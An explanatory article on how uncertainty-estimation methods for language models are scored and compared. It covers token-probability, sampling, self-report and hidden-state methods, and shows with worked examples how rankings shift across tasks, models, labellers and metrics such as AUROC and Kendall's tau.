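# Why rankings of uncertainty estimation methods for language models change across models and tasks

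## What uncertainty methods measure and how they are compared

An uncertainty method gives each answer from a large language model a score that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. These scores are useful because a model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 of them. Such studies disagree about which method is best. The ranking often changes with the model, the task, how answers are marked right or wrong, and the statistic used to summarize the results.

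### What the scores are for

The simplest use of an uncertainty score is to decide whether to show an answer. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shows the user the model's answer only if its score passes a threshold, and otherwise prints "I do not know". A hospital could instead send the doubtful answers to a clinician, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025), a review of language models in medicine, describes one popular method as ready for use as a safety gate. Other systems respond to high uncertainty by checking the answer against a second source or searching for documents. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) also lists asking the user to clarify a vague question and going back over the reasoning.

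Uncertainty methods are harder to test than to use because, even when a question has a reference answer, there is no reference value for how uncertain a model should have been about it. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) call this missing ground truth a fundamental challenge in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Benchmarks instead test whether a method's scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

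*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) aptly calls the link with correctness a stand-in. If a model has absorbed a common misconception and repeats it every time, a method that measures how much the model's output varies will accurately show little variation, but a test based on correctness will count that result as a failure.

Comparing uncertainty methods also requires a definition of failure. Liang and colleagues separate the target (what the score should predict), the criterion (the rule that decides whether an answer meets the target) and the metric (how well the scores track the result). Correctness is the usual target. Some studies instead target hallucination, which strictly means a fluent statement unsupported by the evidence the model should rely on. Agnimo and colleagues stress that this differs from being incorrect, because a sentence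 can be true and still have no support in the document the model had to summarise. Many papers nevertheless use "hallucination" loosely for any wrong answer.

### Four families of methods

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Token-probability methods work from these numbers. If the n tokens of an answer had probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the probability of the whole answer is their product, and the usual score is its negative logarithm:

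−log P(answer) = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

The score is zero when every token had probability 1 and grows as the probabilities fall. Each extra token can only add to the sum, so long answers tend to score higher, and many studies divide by the number of tokens:

−(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) argued in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this division amounts to assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length. They considered the assumption approximately valid in some settings and doubtful in others, and found little theoretical support for it.

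Methods in this family assume that a model without the answer spreads its probability over several alternatives, so whatever it writes gets a smaller share. There is good evidence for this in simple settings. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports results for DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam set. Entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when one option has all the probability, averaged 0.844 on right answers and 1.567 on wrong ones. The chosen option had an average probability of 0.554 when right and 0.249 when wrong. These averages don't show how much the two groups overlap. Also, a multiple-choice exam allows only one way to write each option, whereas a free-text answer can be worded in many ways.

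Kuhn and colleagues built their method around that difference. In their example, a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "Rome" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over the written answers is still 0.94, although the model now gives Paris a total probability of 0.9. Their method adds up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning before computing the entropy, which lowers it to 0.33.

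This is semantic entropy, the best-known sampling method. Sampling methods draw several answers to the same question and measure how far they disagree. The computation has three steps:

1. Sample answers from the model, typically about ten.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers go into one group if each entails the other in the context of the question, which a second language model decides. When Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled cases, it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.
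3. Add up the probabilities within each group, rescale them to sum to 1, and take the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) × log P(meaning)

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version for models that return only text. It replaces P(meaning) with the share of samples in each group and performed about as well. Cruder methods count the distinct meanings or measure how many words the samples have in common.

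All sampling methods rely on errors varying between samples. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed would have produced a different claim. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names KRAS G12C and sometimes names KRAS G12D. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this behaviour to training that rewards a fluent answer over an abstention. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not help when the model has learned something false and repeats it. Semantic entropy can also flag correct answers. In one of their cases, the samples gave the launch of a television service as "1998" or "1 October 1998", and the grouping step treated these as different meanings.

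Self-report methods put the question to the model itself. The standard one is P(True), from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The prompt repeats the question, adds the model's own proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The method then reads the probability of option A, whichever letter the model would print:

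uncertainty = 1 − P(True)

Some software uses −log P(True), which ranks answers in the same order. In one variant, the prompt also lists several other answers sampled from the model, labelled as brainstormed ideas. This clearly helped with short answers but helped less with long ones, such as programs and worked maths.

Using P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct, assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model's answers were correct far more often when P(True) was above 50% than they were overall. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models, which suggests that models have the most trouble catching their own errors.

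A simpler self-report method asks the model to write out an estimate of its uncertainty, which requires no access to token probabilities. The prompt in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) defines uncertainty as "the probability that your answer would be wrong" and asks for an estimate. Xia and colleagues warn that models tend to overstate their confidence, which they attribute to training on human feedback.

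Internal-state methods look further inside. As a model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, the hidden state. Attention weights set how much each token draws on the tokens up to and including itself. AttentionScore takes the weight a that every token places on itself in each of the H attention heads of the middle layer, and computes

AttentionScore = −(1/H) × Σ log a

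with the sum running over all heads and tokens. EigenScore samples S answers, takes the hidden state at the end of each, and averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues λ of their covariance matrix:

EigenScore = (1/S) × Σ log λ

It rises when the hidden states point in many different directions, so it amounts to a disagreement measure that never compares the texts.

Other methods in this family train a classifier on hidden states. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output, called P(IK) for "I know", to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They derived the labels from 30 sampled answers per question.

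A model's internal states may reveal more about its uncertainty than its output does. Agnimo and colleagues start from the premise that unreliability may show in the model's processing before it fully shows in the token probabilities. Liang and colleagues argue more formally that the hidden state determines the token probabilities, which in turn determine the distribution over meanings, with some information lost at each step. They give the example of a maths question on which a very small model's sampled answers agree on a wrong result while its hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty.

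The argument is sound as far as it goes, but information that is present still has to be extracted, which usually takes a classifier and labelled data. The method then also relies on new questions resembling the training ones. For example, P(IK) trained on trivia reached an AUROC (a measure of separation where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.864 on trivia but 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion task. The LAMBADA score rose to 0.853 when the training data included that task.

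### One question, three scores

In an invented example, a model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" would write "Canberra" with probability 0.40, "It is Canberra" with 0.20, "Canberra, of course" with 0.10, "Sydney" with 0.25 and "Melbourne" with 0.05. It answers "Canberra", which has three tokens: "Can" with probability 0.5, "berra" with 1.0 and an end mark with 0.8. The product of these probabilities is 0.40, so the sequence score is −log 0.40 = 0.92 (natural logarithms throughout). Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.31.

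Semantic entropy merges the three Canberra wordings into one meaning with probability 0.70, alongside Sydney at 0.25 and Melbourne at 0.05. The entropy over these three meanings is 0.75, compared with 1.42 over the five wordings. In practice, the method uses only sampled answers. If seven of ten samples meant Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, the count-based version would give 0.80.

Self-report methods use the model's own assessment of its answer. If the model is shown its answer and assigns a probability of 0.85 to "True", the uncertainty is 0.15. If it is prompted to state its confidence instead, it might output 90%, for an uncertainty of 0.10.

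A sequence score of 0.92 and a P(True) score of 0.15 are on different scales, and each is high or low only relative to the same method's scores for other answers. Suppose we ask the same model to name the largest desert on Earth. The reference answer is Antarctica, but the model writes "The Sahara" with probability 0.60, "Sahara" with 0.35 and "Antarctica" with 0.05. Its answer, "The Sahara", gets a sequence score of 0.51 and a semantic entropy of 0.20. Both are lower than for Canberra, so both methods rate the wrong answer as less uncertain. If P(True) is 0.55, the P(True) score is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, well above the 0.15 for Canberra, so this method correctly rates the wrong answer as more uncertain.

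### The stages of a comparison

Researchers produce a published ranking the same way, but with thousands of answers. The process has six stages, and a different choice at any of them can change the order of the methods.

1. Choose the questions and the model. One dataset paired with one model forms a panel, the unit within which a study ranks methods. Agnimo and colleagues used four datasets and three models, hence 12 panels. Difficulty is a choice too: Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages that accompany some of their questions, because with the passages the models made too few mistakes to study.

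2. Generate the answers. Farquhar and colleagues drew one answer at low temperature, a setting that favours the likeliest tokens, and treated it as the model's reply. They drew ten more at a higher temperature for the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues found that the temperature and the sampling procedure can significantly affect their own method and its rivals alike.

3. Compute the scores. One name can cover several formulas. The approximation that Kuhn and colleagues printed for semantic entropy gives every group of answers equal weight, while the 2024 version weights each group by its probability. On the invented numbers above, the equal-weight formula gives 1.58 for Canberra and 1.52 for the Sahara, where the weighted one gives 0.75 and 0.20. A wide gap almost closes.

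4. Label the answers. Something has to mark each answer right or wrong. This labeller may be a person, an exact match with the reference, a word-overlap measure such as ROUGE, or an LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to decide whether the answer is correct. Santilli and colleagues varied only the labeller and saw the ranking change. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, picked the labeller on purpose to lift particular methods into the top three.

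5. Apply a metric. AUROC is the most common and looks only at the order of the scores. Other metrics ask whether stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, or how much quality improves when a system discards its most doubtful answers.

6. Average over the panels and rank. Farquhar and colleagues averaged over 30 combinations of task and model. Semantic entropy came first with an AUROC of 0.790, followed by P(True) at 0.698, entropy without grouping at 0.691 and a classifier on hidden states at 0.687. The lead is large. The other three lie within 0.011 of one another, so their order could turn on a small change at any earlier stage.

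### Counting pairs: AUROC and Kendall's tau

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It is calculated over all possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, as the fraction in which the wrong answer scores higher, with ties counted as half.

Here are the Canberra and Sahara answers with four more, again invented.

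| Answer | Label | Sequence score | Semantic entropy | 1 − P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Canberra | right | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 2. The Sahara | wrong | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3. | right | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 4. | right | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5. | wrong | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 6. | wrong | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.60 |

Three wrong and three right answers make nine pairs. Under semantic entropy, answers 5 and 6 each outscore all three right answers, which gives six pairs. The Sahara outscores only answer 3, which brings the total to seven of nine, an AUROC of 0.78. Counted the same way, P(True) gets eight pairs, an AUROC of 0.89, and the sequence score gets six, an AUROC of 0.67. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones. Multiplying a column of scores by ten would not change its AUROC, so AUROC can compare methods whose scores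 have different units. For the same reason, as Kadavath and colleagues note, it does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

A more lenient labeller might accept "The Sahara" because it is the largest hot desert. That leaves two wrong and four right answers, which make eight pairs. Semantic entropy orders all eight correctly and scores 1.00, the sequence score orders seven correctly (0.88), and P(True) drops to six (0.75). Changing this one label moves P(True) from first place to last, even though each method's uncertainty scores for the answers stay the same.

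Kendall's tau puts a number on how far two such rankings agree. It also counts pairs, but pairs of methods:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

With the strict labeller, P(True) ranks first, then semantic entropy, then the sequence score. With the lenient one, semantic entropy ranks first, then the sequence score, then P(True). Only one of the three pairs of methods, semantic entropy and the sequence score, keeps its order, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

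Identical rankings have a tau of 1, fully reversed rankings have a tau of −1, and unrelated rankings have a tau of about 0. Without ties, the share of method pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.1 therefore means that 55% of pairs keep their order, only slightly more than the 50% that would keep it on average if the methods were shuffled at random.

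## How much the rankings change

Agnimo and colleagues ranked their 46 methods by AUROC on each of the 12 panels and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. When the model stayed the same and the task changed, the average tau was between 0.09 and 0.13, so a method's rank on one task gave almost no information about its rank on another.

### Four tasks and three models

The four tasks test different failures:

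- RAGTruth asks the model to summarise a document, answer questions from a passage or describe structured data. Human annotators marked every stretch of text that the source contradicted or did not support. One marked stretch makes the whole answer a failure.
- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions written from Wikipedia pages, without showing the model the page. A wrong answer is a failure.
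- LongWiki asks for long answers. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The quality score is the harmonic mean of two numbers: the share of claims with support, and the count of supported claims divided by 32 (capped at 1). An answer with 20 supported claims out of 40 gets 0.50 and 0.625, for a score of 0.56. Anything below 0.5 is a failure.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that do not exist. The model fails if it accepts the premise.

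An LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, labelled the answers for the last three tasks.

Agnimo and colleagues used three small, old models (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat) because RAGTruth's human labels belong to specific answers that those models had already written. To score the answers, they ran each one back through the model that wrote it and read off the token probabilities. All the sampling methods used the same ten samples per question, and all the formulas came from one software library, so differences in code cannot explain changes in rank.

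If tau is converted into the share of method pairs that keep their order, the results look like this:

| What changes | Mean tau | Pairs that keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| The task, with the model fixed | 0.09 to 0.13 | 54.5% to 56.5% |
| The model, on LongWiki | 0.71 | 85.5% |
| The model, on PreciseWikiQA | 0.66 | 83% |
| The model, on RAGTruth | 0.34 | 67% |
| The model, on NonExistentRefusal | 0.30 | 65% |

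The 46 methods form 1,035 pairs. Changing the task reverses the order of about 43% to 46% of them, while a random shuffle would reverse 50% on average. Changing the model reverses far fewer pairs on the two Wikipedia tasks, but it still reverses about a third on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal.

Agnimo and colleagues conclude that the task affects the rankings more than the model does. That is true of the tasks and models they tested, but they chose the tasks to be unlike one another, while two of the three models are different sizes of the same release. A more varied set of models could well have narrowed the difference.

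The tasks also differ in several ways. Reference answers on PreciseWikiQA average about six tokens, while RAGTruth answers average 194. People labelled one task and a language model labelled the others. The share of failures ranges from 57% in one RAGTruth panel to 96% in one NonExistentRefusal panel. Any of these differences could produce a tau of 0.1 between tasks, and the study can't separate their effects. Its checks suggest that neither answer length nor the choice of judge fully explains the low correlation. Some of the disagreement between models may also be sampling error. Llama-2-7B rejected the false premise in only 72 of 2,000 cases, so every AUROC in that panel depends on how a method scored those 72 answers.

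### What stays in place

The table below gives AUROC for seven of the methods, averaged over the three models.

| Method | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CocoaMSP | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
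| LUQ | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

CCP and CocoaMSP offer the best combination of a high average and a steady rank. CCP (claim-conditioned probability) is a token-probability method that tries to ignore uncertainty about wording. For each token, it takes the model's ten likeliest alternatives and asks an entailment model whether each one would preserve the meaning, contradict it or do neither. It then computes

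CCP(token) = (probability of alternatives that preserve the meaning) / (probability of those that preserve or contradict it)

and multiplies these values over the answer. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the product. Suppose a model has written "The service launched in 1998", having given "1998" a probability of 0.5, "1999" 0.2 and "October" 0.3. "October" doesn't conflict with 1998, so CCP leaves it out and gives the token 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 instead of 0.5.

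CocoaMSP multiplies the ordinary sequence score by the average dissimilarity between sampled answers. The result is high only when the answer is improbable and the samples disagree.

The bottom of the ranking is steadier than the top. Its regular occupants are density methods, which treat an answer as uncertain when its hidden states look unusual. The basic version, Mahalanobis distance, averages the hidden states over the answer into one vector e and measures how far it lies from the mean μ of a set of training answers, scaled by their covariance Σ:

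distance = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ))

This method and a relative version of it were each among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 panels. A third method, Robust Density Estimation, was among the bottom five in 7. Agnimo and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that wrong answers don't necessarily look unusual, since the same model also writes the right ones.

Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 on RAGTruth, which means that unsupported answers usually lay closer to the training mean than supported ones. Reversing the sign would raise the AUROC to 0.73, higher than that of any of the 46 methods on that task. But the reversed score would be no better than chance on PreciseWikiQA (0.50), and on NonExistentRefusal it would get 0.82 with Llama-2-7B and 0.40 with Llama-2-13B. Choosing the right sign therefore requires labelled answers from the same setting.

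### Large reversals, near-ties and collapses

Tau counts every swapped pair equally, whether the methods are far apart or almost level. The panels contain three quite different kinds of change.

Two methods can swap places by a wide margin when the task changes. LUQ is a sampling method that averages how strongly the sampled answers entail one another. With Llama-2-13B, it beats AttentionScore by 0.72 to 0.57 on PreciseWikiQA and by 0.68 to 0.47 on LongWiki, but loses by 0.40 to 0.87 on NonExistentRefusal. The standard deviations are 0.02 or less, so these gaps are too large to be noise, and someone who chose a method based on the wrong task would get much worse results.

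Other swaps are between methods that perform almost equally well. Perplexity ranks answers by the sequence score divided by length, and mean token entropy averages the spread of the model's probabilities at each step. With Mistral, mean token entropy leads 0.72 to 0.71 on PreciseWikiQA, and perplexity leads 0.53 to 0.52 on LongWiki, where each figure has a standard deviation of 0.02. This swap lowers tau as much as the one between LUQ and AttentionScore, although the choice between the two methods would make little difference to a user. A ranking of 46 methods, many of them closely related, will have many swaps like this, so a low tau somewhat exaggerates the practical problem.

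The most worrying change is when a method that worked stops working. On RAGTruth, CocoaMSP scores 0.75 with Mistral but only 0.50, which is chance, with Llama-2-7B. Sequence probability drops from 0.76 to 0.53. CCP also stops working on the same panel, so it is steady only relative to the other methods. A ranking can hide these failures, because the best method still ranks first even if they all get worse.

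Some methods do much worse than chance. With Llama-2-13B on NonExistentRefusal, perplexity has an AUROC of 0.25, so a system that withheld the answers with the highest perplexity would mostly withhold good ones. The sequence score, which isn't divided by length, has an AUROC of 0.76 on the same answers.

### Seventeen datasets and newer models

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested fewer methods on a much wider range of tasks. It compared 16 methods on 17 datasets covering eight scenarios: question answering, answering from retrieved documents, summarisation, mathematics, science, code, tool use and multilingual reading. It used Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, plus a 70B model for selected runs. Every method received the same prompts and answers and, where needed, the same five extra samples. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an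 abstention, and the comparison excluded abstentions.

Across the 32 combinations of eight scenarios and four models, nine of the 16 methods come first at least once. MIND, a classifier trained on the hidden states the model produces while writing, comes first most often, in 13 combinations. It scores 0.92 on tool use with Llama-3.1-8B but 0.54, barely above chance, on code with Qwen3-14B.

Four classifiers trained on hidden states (MIND, SAPLMA, PRISM and SEP) took 24 of the 32 first places, so these results are more consistent than the number of winners suggests. The 46 methods that Agnimo and colleagues compared included no such classifier, and their density methods, which also read hidden states, did badly. This suggests that hidden states carry information about errors and that measuring how unusual the states are is a poor way to extract it. But Li and colleagues split every dataset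 into training, validation and test parts, which gave the classifiers an advantage because they could learn from questions much like those they were tested on.

On Llama-3.2-3B, methods that used internal states did no better on average than other methods. They averaged 0.659, compared with 0.665 for methods that used probabilities and 0.661 for methods that read only text. Nearly all of the variation was between methods of the same type. Among those that used internal states, MIND averaged 0.75 and CCS, another trained method, averaged 0.57.

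Rankings can also reverse by a large margin between tasks when the model, prompting and labelling procedures stay the same. With Llama-3.2-3B, self-evaluation (the same idea as P(True)) beats perplexity on code by 0.77 to 0.54, but perplexity leads on multilingual reading by 0.79 to 0.52.

The exact figures may be unreliable because the experiments used a single random seed and the scenario results have no error bars. On Qwen3-8B, perplexity and length-normalised entropy also have identical AUROCs to four digits in four of the eight scenarios. This looks like a mistake, since perplexity uses a single answer while length-normalised entropy uses five samples.

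The scenario table has 544 AUROCs. More than thirty are between 0.50 and 0.52, but none is below 0.50. If so many methods are close to chance, some should fall below it. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark reports whichever direction of the score works better. That would turn an AUROC of 0.32, which the Agnimo panels show for semantic entropy on RAGTruth with Mistral, into 0.68. It would hide cases in which a method tends to assign more uncertainty to correct answers than to wrong ones, and it could also create or hide reversals in the rankings.

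### The earlier attempt at a common test

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) compared methods on eleven tasks to find out which work best. The tasks covered question answering, translation, summarisation and checking claims in generated biographies. They used Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B to test methods that need access to the model, and the chat versions of these models and GPT-4o-mini to test text-only methods.

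For most tasks they measured the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which is the quality gain from discarding a system's most uncertain answers, as a share of the best possible gain. A PRR of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than discarding answers at random. Agnimo and colleagues used the same software and found that PRR and AUROC rank methods almost identically within a panel. This makes the two studies easier to compare than most, so several of the 2024 conclusions can be checked.

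Two of Vashurin and colleagues' conclusions have held up well. Pure density methods did badly on nearly everything in their tests, and did badly again in 2026. CCP, which they recommended, had the best results for checking individual claims in English, Arabic and Russian and tied with P(True) in Chinese. For English biographies written by Mistral, it reached an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for sequence probability.

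They called plain sequence probability a strong and robust baseline across all tasks and complained, fairly, that many papers leave it out. It belongs in every comparison because it takes little compute and often performs well, but its results vary too much to call it robust. With Stable LM, it was the best method on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set, but on news summaries its PRR was −0.24 under one quality measure and −0.09 under another, which is worse than discarding summaries at random. The later results are also mixed, with 0.76 on PreciseWikiQA with Mistral and 0.52 on LongWiki.

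Vashurin and colleagues also advised using token-probability methods for short answers and sampling methods for long ones. For outputs of one or two characters, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.71, while DegMat, a sampling method that measures average disagreement between answers, had 0.64. For outputs above 210 characters, sequence probability had 0.26 and DegMat had 0.63.

The results on LongWiki support this advice, where the best methods check sampled answers for contradictions and score 0.65. But answer length alone doesn't determine which method works best. RAGTruth answers are also long, yet the same methods score about 0.4 there, while sequence probability scores 0.64. RAGTruth tests whether a supplied document supports the answer, and the model can repeat an unsupported statement in every sample, which leaves no contradiction to find.

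SAR is a sampling method that gives extra weight to the words that carry the meaning and to samples that resemble the others. Its results vary widely by task in the 2026 panels, where it averages 0.71 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.59 on LongWiki, but 0.41 on RAGTruth and 0.43 on NonExistentRefusal. Vashurin and colleagues had singled it out as consistently among the most effective methods for short and long outputs. It looked dependable then partly because the 2024 tasks included nothing like RAGTruth or NonExistentRefusal.

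Results from newer models have also weakened the case against self-report methods. In 2024, P(True) had an average PRR of 0.03 on question answering with Stable LM and −0.03 with Mistral. Vashurin and colleagues suggested that the models were too small to recognise gaps in their own knowledge. But small size alone doesn't explain the earlier failure, because in the tests by Li and colleagues, self-evaluation reached 0.76 on mathematics and 0.77 on code with Llama-3.2-3B, which is less than half the size of either model.

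The 2024 results already contained an exception for stated confidence. On MMLU with GPT-4o-mini, the best stated-confidence prompt had a PRR of 0.44, compared with 0.32 for the best sampling method. On TriviaQA, which has free-text trivia questions, sampling did better, with 0.60 to 0.55. Xia and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B. Stated confidence came first on TruthfulQA, which they ran as multiple choice, but did poorly on TriviaQA, where methods that check entailment between samples did best.

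Answer format does not fully explain the changes in ranking. Xia and colleagues also ran SimpleQA, a set of very hard short questions with free-text answers. Stated confidence and P(True) did best there, and discarding the answers that the entailment methods rated most uncertain did not improve accuracy.

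## How errors in marking answers reorder the methods

Every AUROC in the last section depends on labels for which answers were wrong, and every labeller makes mistakes. Mistakes unrelated to the uncertainty scores pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but, on average, keep the methods in the same order. If the mistakes and the scores both depend on something else, such as answer length, a poor method can rank above a good one.

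### Mistakes unrelated to the score

AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random right one. If the labels contain mistakes, it actually compares an answer with a "wrong" label and an answer with a "right" label. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of "wrong" labels that are true, and b the share of "right" labels that are true. Suppose also that, among answers that really are right, the labeller is equally likely to reject one with a high score and one with a low score, and that the same holds among wrong answers. Each pair then falls into one of four cases:

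| Answer with the "wrong" label | Answer with the "right" label | Probability | Chance that the "wrong" one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| really wrong | really right | ab | A |
| really wrong | really wrong | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| really right | really right | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| really right | really wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

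measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

Santilli and colleagues derive the same result in a longer form. The factor (a + b − 1) is the same for every method, so in expectation the gaps between methods shrink by that factor, but their order stays the same as long as a + b is greater than 1. This condition holds for any labeller better than guessing.

The size of the factor depends heavily on how many answers are wrong. Suppose a labeller flips 10% of labels at random and two methods have true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70:

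| Share of answers really wrong | a | b | a + b − 1 | 0.80 becomes | 0.70 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In the last row, 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The labeller marks 45 of them as wrong, but it also marks 95 of the 950 right answers as wrong, so most of its "wrong" labels are false. The gap between the methods falls from 0.10 to about 0.03, and sampling error can easily reverse a gap that small.

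The same thing happens when right answers are rare, as in Agnimo and colleagues' panel, which had only 72 successes among 2,000 answers. If a judge flipped 2% of the labels in a panel like that, about a third of the "right" labels would be false, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.69.

Ielanskyi and colleagues, in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a simpler formula for labels that flip with probability p:

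measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p

This is the formula above with a and b both equal to 1 − p, which holds when half the answers are wrong. Their derivation states that it assumes balanced classes, but the formula is easy to misapply when they are unbalanced. If 10% of labels are flipped and the true AUROC is 0.80, it predicts an observed AUROC of 0.74 regardless of how many answers are wrong. When only 5% are wrong, the correct figure is 0.59.

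They also point out that random mistakes cancel out only on average. A study usually labels its answers once, so the mistakes fall on particular answers, and by chance those answers may suit one method better than another.

### Mistakes that depend on length

Many studies label answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Against the reference "Paris", the answer "The capital is Paris" has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4. This is below the commonly used threshold of 0.5, so the answer is marked wrong.

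When the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words gets an F1 of 2/(n + 1). Correct answers of four or more words therefore fail at a threshold of 0.5, and those of six or more fail at 0.3.

Sequence probability also falls as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 3-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a 12-token answer 0.28. The method therefore gives a long correct answer a high uncertainty score. ROUGE-L labels the same answer "wrong", and this agreement raises the method's AUROC.

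A bias like this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right (40 short, 20 long) and 40 are wrong (20 short, 20 long). One method uses length as its score. The other has a true AUROC of 0.80, and its scores are unrelated to length among the right answers and among the wrong ones. The labeller rejects all 40 wrong answers but also rejects the 20 long right ones.

| Method | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
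|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Method unrelated to length | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The formula applies to the better method because the marking mistakes are unrelated to its score. Forty of the 60 "wrong" labels are correct, as are all the "right" labels, so the factor is 0.67 and the measured AUROC is 0.70. Every answer labeled "right" is now short, while two thirds of those labeled "wrong" are long. Length alone therefore ranks two thirds of the pairs of "right" and "wrong" answers in agreement with the labels and ties on the rest, which gives it a measured AUROC of 0.83.

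Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for marking errors that depend on the answer. In it, the distortion of a method's measured AUROC depends on how many answers are mislabeled and how differently the method ranks mislabeled and correctly labeled answers. But the formula assigns 0.5 to every pair of answers with the same true label. In the example above, long right answers always score higher than short right ones, so those pairs should count as 1. The formula therefore predicts a measured AUROC for length of 0.67 instead of 0.83, missing about two thirds of the inflation.

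Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as another possible shared cause besides length, since unusual wording lowers an answer's probability and also makes it less likely to match the reference. Labelling errors can also make a method's measured AUROC too low, if the method tends to give lower uncertainty scores to the answers that the labeller wrongly rejects.

### The same answers under seven labellers

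Santilli and colleagues tested this on eight uncertainty methods, four question-answering datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They kept the answers and uncertainty scores fixed and changed the labeller. Their seven labellers included word-overlap measures, measures that compare numerical representations of the answer and the reference, and two language-model judges. One was Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to decide whether the answer matched the reference. The other was AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another.

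Four people marked each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B to test which labellers could be trusted. They judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge. The two language-model judges agreed with them best, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer if it contains every word of the reference in order. Most of the other labellers agreed poorly with people, and some showed no agreement because their thresholds gave nearly every answer the same label.

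The three labellers that agreed most with human judgments produced fairly similar rankings of the methods, though the AUROCs varied. A few labelling errors unrelated to the uncertainty scores would have this effect. Sequence probability, perplexity and the trained classifiers moved sharply in the rankings under the other labellers.

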